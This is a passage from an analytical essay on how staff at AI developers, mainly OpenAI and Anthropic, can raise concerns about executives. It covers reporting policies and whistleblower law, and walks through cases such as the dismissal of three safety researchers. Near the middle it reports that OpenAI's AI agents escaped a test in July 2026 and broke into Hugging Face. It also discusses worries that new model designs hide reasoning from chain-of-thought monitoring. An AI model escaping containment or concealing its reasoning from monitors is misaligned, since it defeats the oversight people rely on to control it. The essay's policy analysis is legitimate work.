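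The officer might well have taken part in approving the launch. If the engineer suspects him too, her report goes to Daniela Amodei, the president, under the policy as AIWI describes it. Amodei might act on it at once, but the engineer can't know that in advance. As one of only three people who saw the message, she may reasonably decide not to accuse the chief executive to his sister. The employee in the 2024 discussion conceded that anonymity does little for someone when only a few people could have written the report.

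SB 53 would protect her in either company because she works on testing and the test concerns a catastrophic risk. If the developer's published framework required the test, falsifying the result would probably also violate the Act. She should receive monthly updates, and the independent directors should see her report within a quarter. She could also go straight to the attorney general, whose hotline OpenAI mentions in its policy. With the launch three days away, the attorney general may be the only recipient over whom the chief executive has no power, but a state office seems unlikely to evaluate a biological weapons test in that time.

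If the developer is publicly listed, the engineer may have another protection. A company may be committing securities fraud if it tells investors that it tests its models rigorously while its chief executive falsifies the results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation could then cover her internal report. AIWI explains that the more generous Dodd-Frank Act would protect her only if she also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company lawyer who learned of the message might also have to report it higher up within the company.

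AIWI advises people in the engineer's position to see their own lawyer before they report anything. It says that 95% of retaliation cases documented by the Commission involved people who had first reported internally. That figure doesn't show how risky internal reporting is. AIWI also says that about three quarters of successful whistleblowers to the Commission had started internally, so people who report internally should make up a large share of retaliation cases whatever the risk. Employers also cannot punish people whose reports they never hear about. To estimate her risk, the engineer would need to know how many people report internally and suffer no harm, which the figures don't include. The advice is still good, because a lawyer can tell her which of these laws applies before she tells anyone at work.

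### A doubt about honesty with no clear breach

Suppose that nobody falsified a test. The chief executive tells the head of a research team that the launch will wait for more testing. The head of product says the chief executive told him the same day that it won't wait. A month later, a director mentions that the chief executive had assured the board that both the research head and the product head were happy with the schedule. This is the third such episode in a year, and each has an innocent explanation.

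At OpenAI, misconduct does not include "purely interpersonal issues" unless they involve a breach of policy or law. A disagreement between colleagues about what was said in a conversation could easily seem interpersonal. OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. But it encourages people to report something that feels "off", even if they are unsure whether it is misconduct. The research head would be entitled to use the Integrity Line, but whoever read her report would have good grounds for closing it.

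She might do better to describe a safety concern. The compliance team would then have to find out whether the people deciding on the launch had accurate information, which would mean asking the head of product and perhaps a director what they had been told. The inquiry would be about the schedule, and nobody would have to call the chief executive a liar, but it could still reveal that he had given three people different accounts. This approach would work only for episodes that concern safety, and only if someone compared the results with the two earlier episodes.

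Anthropic's policy on RSP breaches would not cover the episode unless the inconsistent statements had affected something the RSP requires, such as a risk report. SB 53 would not clearly cover it either. The Act prohibits a developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the legislature probably did not intend this to cover a chief executive's remark to his own board about a colleague's opinion.

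Fiduciary duty is the most promising legal category for reports on executives. OpenAI tells staff that California's hotline accepts reports of "violations of fiduciary responsibility", and a chief executive who deliberately misleads directors may be committing one. But three inconsistent conversations are very weak evidence for an attorney general, and are more useful to a director, who can soon ask the chief executive about them.

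A written policy could cover this case without encouraging gossip. It could tell staff to report concerns about a top executive's candour with the board to the lead independent director, who would keep a confidential record and decide when it justifies asking questions. English schools already handle low-level concerns in roughly this way. In the invented case, the lead director would have had the first two episodes on file when the third occurred.

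### The case for raising concerns informally

The Anthropic employee who described the reporting line in 2024 did not expect to use it. The employee would have posted a concern about the RSP in the most relevant internal chat channel, usually one that all staff could read, where colleagues already asked whether things complied with the policy. The employee was also willing to raise any concern that seemed at all plausible with either of the Amodeis, in person or in writing, and believed that they would listen and follow up.

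There is good reason to work this way, because most safety problems are mistakes, and the person who can fix a mistake is often in the same chat channel. OpenAI argues similarly in its policy that resolving a safety concern often takes a lot of context. A public thread also serves as a shared log where people who have noticed related problems can see each other's messages. A company will probably hear about problems sooner if people ask questions openly than if they fill in forms.

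Complaints about the chief executive lose most of these advantages. A public post would warn him and reveal who wrote it. Colleagues might then tell her less, and others who had noticed something similar might wait to see what happened to her.

Trust in leaders also varies within a company. An employee who is on good terms with the founders can criticise them directly, but a contractor six weeks into the job may never have met them. The employee may be entirely right to trust the Amodeis, but that doesn't help the contractor, who has less evidence about them and more to lose.

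The employee also argued that directors' personal incentives are a poor guide to how a board will behave. That may be right about a particular board, since people sometimes act against their interests. But staff have to decide whether to speak before they know how the directors will behave, and a director's incentives are among the few things they can check from outside. Hastings does not work for Dario Amodei and is not related to him. If Anthropic named Hastings to receive reports about either sibling, employees who trusted the Amodeis could still talk to them directly, and the contractor would have someone else to call.

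## What happened to staff warnings at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Staff at AI companies have taken concerns about management to most of the people and groups they might choose. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI, where employees have written to directors, emailed executives, argued on Slack and talked to safety groups outside the company.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, says he shared the memo with some directors later in 2023, after a hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology from its internal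 messages.

OpenAI's executives already knew about the hack. They told staff in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. They did not tell the public or the FBI because the hacker had taken no customer information and they believed he had no ties to a foreign government.

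OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, saying he had leaked information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. According to Aschenbrenner's account in a podcast interview, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board and later told him explicitly that it would not have dismissed him if not for the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company had dealt with the hack before he joined.

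The directors received this concern, but it is hard to tell what they did about it. Five of the six directors left the board in November 2023, although Altman later returned. If Aschenbrenner sent the memo before then, most of the directors who read it had left by the time OpenAI dismissed him, and their successors may not have known that he had written to the board. A board can guard against this by requiring management to tell a named independent director before it dismisses anyone who has brought the board a concern. That director could then compare the stated reason for the dismissal with the evidence, which outsiders cannot do.

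### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which is reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

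A week earlier, OpenAI's board had formed a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including Altman (OpenAI, 2024). A concern about the chief executive would therefore have gone to a committee he sat on. He left the committee that September.

An OpenAI spokeswoman responded to the letter by defending the company's safety record and agreed that rigorous debate is crucial. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the signatories made few specific charges, and suggests that agreements with their employers may have stopped them from saying more. One specific charge came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Two years later, Rosie Campbell described under oath a release of this kind in India. If the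 concern had gone to someone with access to the release records in 2024, that person could probably have settled the question within a few days.

The letter's most unusual request was for an independent organisation that staff could report to. Neither OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published that October, nor Anthropic's provides one.

### Warnings about security

The Reuters report describes a much longer series of warnings. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. One concern was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read about projects they had nothing to do with. Another was that the company did not regularly check the security of internal tools, including the "sandboxes" in which researchers test new models. Some staff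 came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also hired a new head of information security, Dane Stuckey, in October 2024. So management may have acted on some of the warnings, but slowly. The sources are anonymous and their recollections cover several years, so it is difficult to match a particular warning to a particular director or decision.

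A second case is better documented. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees had sent to top executives months earlier because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say nobody added safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and recognises "a need to move faster".

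The reporters saw the messages, so this account relies less on memory. However, staff at a company like OpenAI probably send many emails about risks, and journalists look for warnings that came true. The emails show that executives heard a relevant warning and prioritised the schedule, but not that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

The two employees had written to people responsible for releasing the models on time. Employees told the Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the daily decisions about security. Anyone who thought those two were neglecting security would have needed to reach the Safety and Security Committee. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any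 of its recommendations. The senator had to ask for this information, so ordinary employees may well not have had it either.

Outsiders who reported flaws had more success through personal contacts than through the official procedure. Patrick Wardle, a security analyst, told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who were responsive.

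### An executive who opposed a product launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who worked on the safety rules for its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denied discriminating against anyone, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to issues she had raised.

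The colleague's complaint about the executive and the executive's own objection to the launch may both have been sincere, and nobody could tell from the order of events which one led to her dismissal. To find out, someone would need to read both her personnel file and the record of the launch dispute, and compare her treatment with that of other executives who faced similar complaints. A human resources department that works for the chief executive is badly placed to do this when he supports the launch.

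### Greg Brockman's donation

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes rules it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". They had pledged another $25 million. In this case, many employees objected openly, and they got part of what they wanted.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI staff first took their concerns about the fund to the policy executives in the global affairs team, and that at a tense meeting in May 2026 they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the fund. On 1 June the company published a post saying that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. Several employees welcomed the post. Transformer argues that the post left out Lehane's part in creating the fund, and quotes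 the head of an affiliated group as naming OpenAI among his funders. Leading the Future says that neither it nor its affiliates ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI says that Lehane gave advice at the start but has no current involvement.

Staff also argued about the donation on Slack, and Lovely obtained some of the messages for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). Engineers and researchers warned that the donation was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive people to Anthropic, according to a summary of the messages in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). Brockman then dropped the second payment and said he regretted that the fund's activities had reflected on the company. He explained that the fund had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

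The first $25 million stayed with the fund, which by late October was spending to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Business Standard, 2026). OpenAI has always described the donation as personal, and Brockman's spokesperson declined to discuss it.

The donation was public, so employees did not have to reveal a secret or prove that it had happened. Many people could object at once, which made it hard to single anyone out, and OpenAI needed researchers whom a competitor would gladly hire. An engineer who is one of three people to have seen a message from the chief executive may also be in demand, but has neither of the other two advantages. Collective pressure can also protect a leader, as it did Altman in November 2023.

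### What Wang, Korbak and Balesni had raised

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper, with Jasmine Wang among its co-authors, arguing that developers should preserve this text because it lets people monitor what a model is doing. All three were working at OpenAI by 2026. That summer Balesni and Korbak grew worried that new designs would let models reason more without writing it down.

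*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes how the concern spread. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written their own version, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

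Korbak was also concerned about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed METR only a limited inquiry.

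Wang's main worry was that AI development was moving too fast. She and other staff at several developers signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow it down.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made the model more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and later that month its security team questioned several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted app. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

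| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once, having asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access |

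The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and they say they never received a written explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

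Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI's fuller reply of 9 October, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not said publicly what the sensitive information was or who received it.

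OpenAI's dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers together is weaker evidence against the company than it seems. An investigation into contacts with outside safety groups will mostly find safety researchers, because those contacts are part of their work. The security team also questioned other people. If it cleared some who had been just as critical of the company, that would support OpenAI's account.

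OpenAI's explanation of Wang's case is hard to follow. She says the company told her she was losing her job for opening an executive's email, but its spokeswoman told the Journal that it had no problem with the access. The remaining explanation is what she did with the contents, and she says she shared them with nobody. OpenAI may have evidence that she did. If so, it could have given her the details in writing without making them public.

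The disappearing messages are inconclusive evidence. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, though the spokeswoman said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to directors in a disappearing email. But deleting messages also removes an employee's best proof that they contained nothing confidential.

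An independent director could resolve much of this by reading the investigators' file, interviewing the three researchers, and reporting whether the evidence supported the stated reasons. OpenAI would not have to reveal its secrets. At present the company asks its staff to trust a decision by the same management the researchers had been criticising.

### Who had a duty to answer their letter

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because, they wrote, each has oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI. Financial Express also lists board members among the addressees.

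The fired safety researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, a claim the directors should be able to check easily.

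The board and its committee have the most authority of the four. Not For Private Gain explains that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors of OpenAI's commercial company to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This rule doesn't require them to answer a letter. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own staff and advises its leadership, so it could hardly overrule those leaders on a dismissal. The Mission Advisory Council, as its name suggests, also advises.

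OpenAI's deadlines for acknowledging a report did not clearly cover an open letter from people who had already lost their jobs, because they belong to a policy for staff who use its internal channels. So probably none of the letter's addressees had a formal duty to reply. The directors still had good reason to, since former employees had told them that staff were now afraid to raise concerns.

The public answers came from management. A research leader wrote to staff the day before the letter became public that the company "strongly agreed" with its recommendations. The reply of 9 October was a note from research leaders. No addressee appears to have replied publicly in its own name, though any of them may have done so privately. OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations also does not resolve the complaint about the dismissals.

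A board needs some technical knowledge to assess a warning about chains of thought. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. The chair, Bret Taylor, said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. Christiano could judge for himself whether a new design made a model harder to monitor, while another director might have to rely on the executives who had approved it.

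### Why telling a private safety group has little legal protection

Some politicians called the three researchers whistleblowers, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, is more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes his view that California law protects people who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who tell the press or a private third party. He knows of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside safety group, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

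The law generally protects reports to people who can act on them and who have some duty to handle them properly. An attorney general can demand documents and a manager can correct the problem, but a private nonprofit can do neither without the company's agreement. Federal trade secret law similarly protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime. If the law protected disclosure to any group that called itself a safety organisation, a company could not keep a new model design secret from competitors for long.

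But the officials whom the law favours as recipients may not understand the reports. An employee who reports that a new design hides a model's reasoning needs a reader who knows what a chain of thought is. This was a good argument for the expert body that the Right to Warn signatories wanted in 2024. A legislature could create one by approving particular organisations, binding them to secrecy and protecting the employees who report to them. Until then, staff need their company's permission to take concerns to outside experts, and they depend on the company to tell them what that permission covers.

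### Outside assessors with permission to listen

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give that permission. In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except for certain categories with a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures.

That exception is understandable, since architectures are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but it limits what staff can say about the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could presumably tell METR that a model had become harder to monitor, but not describe the design that caused this.

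OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of access after the Hugging Face attack, Nolan reports, and has since run a pilot with researchers from both groups inside the company. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. In late September it had also signed a voluntary White House accord that committed it to work with an independent auditor. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) observe that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues two days after signing. They are critics who help AI whistleblowers, but their worry is reasonable, because an assessor learns much less if staff are afraid to talk.

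These arrangements are mainly for examining models and safety practices, though an embedded assessor could still catch some misconduct by executives. In the earlier example of a failed test recorded as a pass, an assessor with access to the internal tools might find the original result. But an assessor has no power to discipline an executive, and management can usually end the contract. OpenAI's process for flagging misalignment, introduced in September 2026, is even less suitable for catching executive misconduct, such as a chief executive misleading the board, because it is meant for problems in a model's behaviour.

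So neither company has given staff an outside recipient for concerns about a senior leader. They could come close to this by adding a clause to the assessors' contracts that requires assessors to report anything they hear about a senior leader directly to a named independent director. The clause would also bar management from ending the contract or cutting off access without that director's consent. The contract should also state what staff may tell the assessor and how, which would have prevented the argument between Korbak and OpenAI about whether he was doing his job.

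### How far these cases represent the rest

Concerns that a company handles well seldom become news. Suppose 100 employees raise serious concerns and their companies handle 90 of them properly. If the press reports half of the ten failures but only one in fifty of the successes, readers will see about five failures and two successes, and would wrongly conclude that companies usually fail. Brockman's change of mind became public in detail only because somebody leaked the Slack messages.

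Nobody knows the real proportions, and some failures are hidden. Some employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and others decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but colleagues who were afraid would be unlikely to say it publicly.

OpenAI dominates the public record partly because it attracts more reporters and lawsuits than its competitors. The best-known recent case at Anthropic is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left in September 2026 with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. A lack of leaked complaints about Anthropic's leaders could mean that they handle concerns well, that staff trust them too much to complain, or that unhappy staff keep quiet.

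Developers could make the record less lopsided by publishing how many concerns they receive about senior leaders, who handled them and how many led to action. Each company probably gets only a few such reports a year, so a yearly count might identify the people involved. Developers could instead publish three-year totals and have an independent director confirm them.
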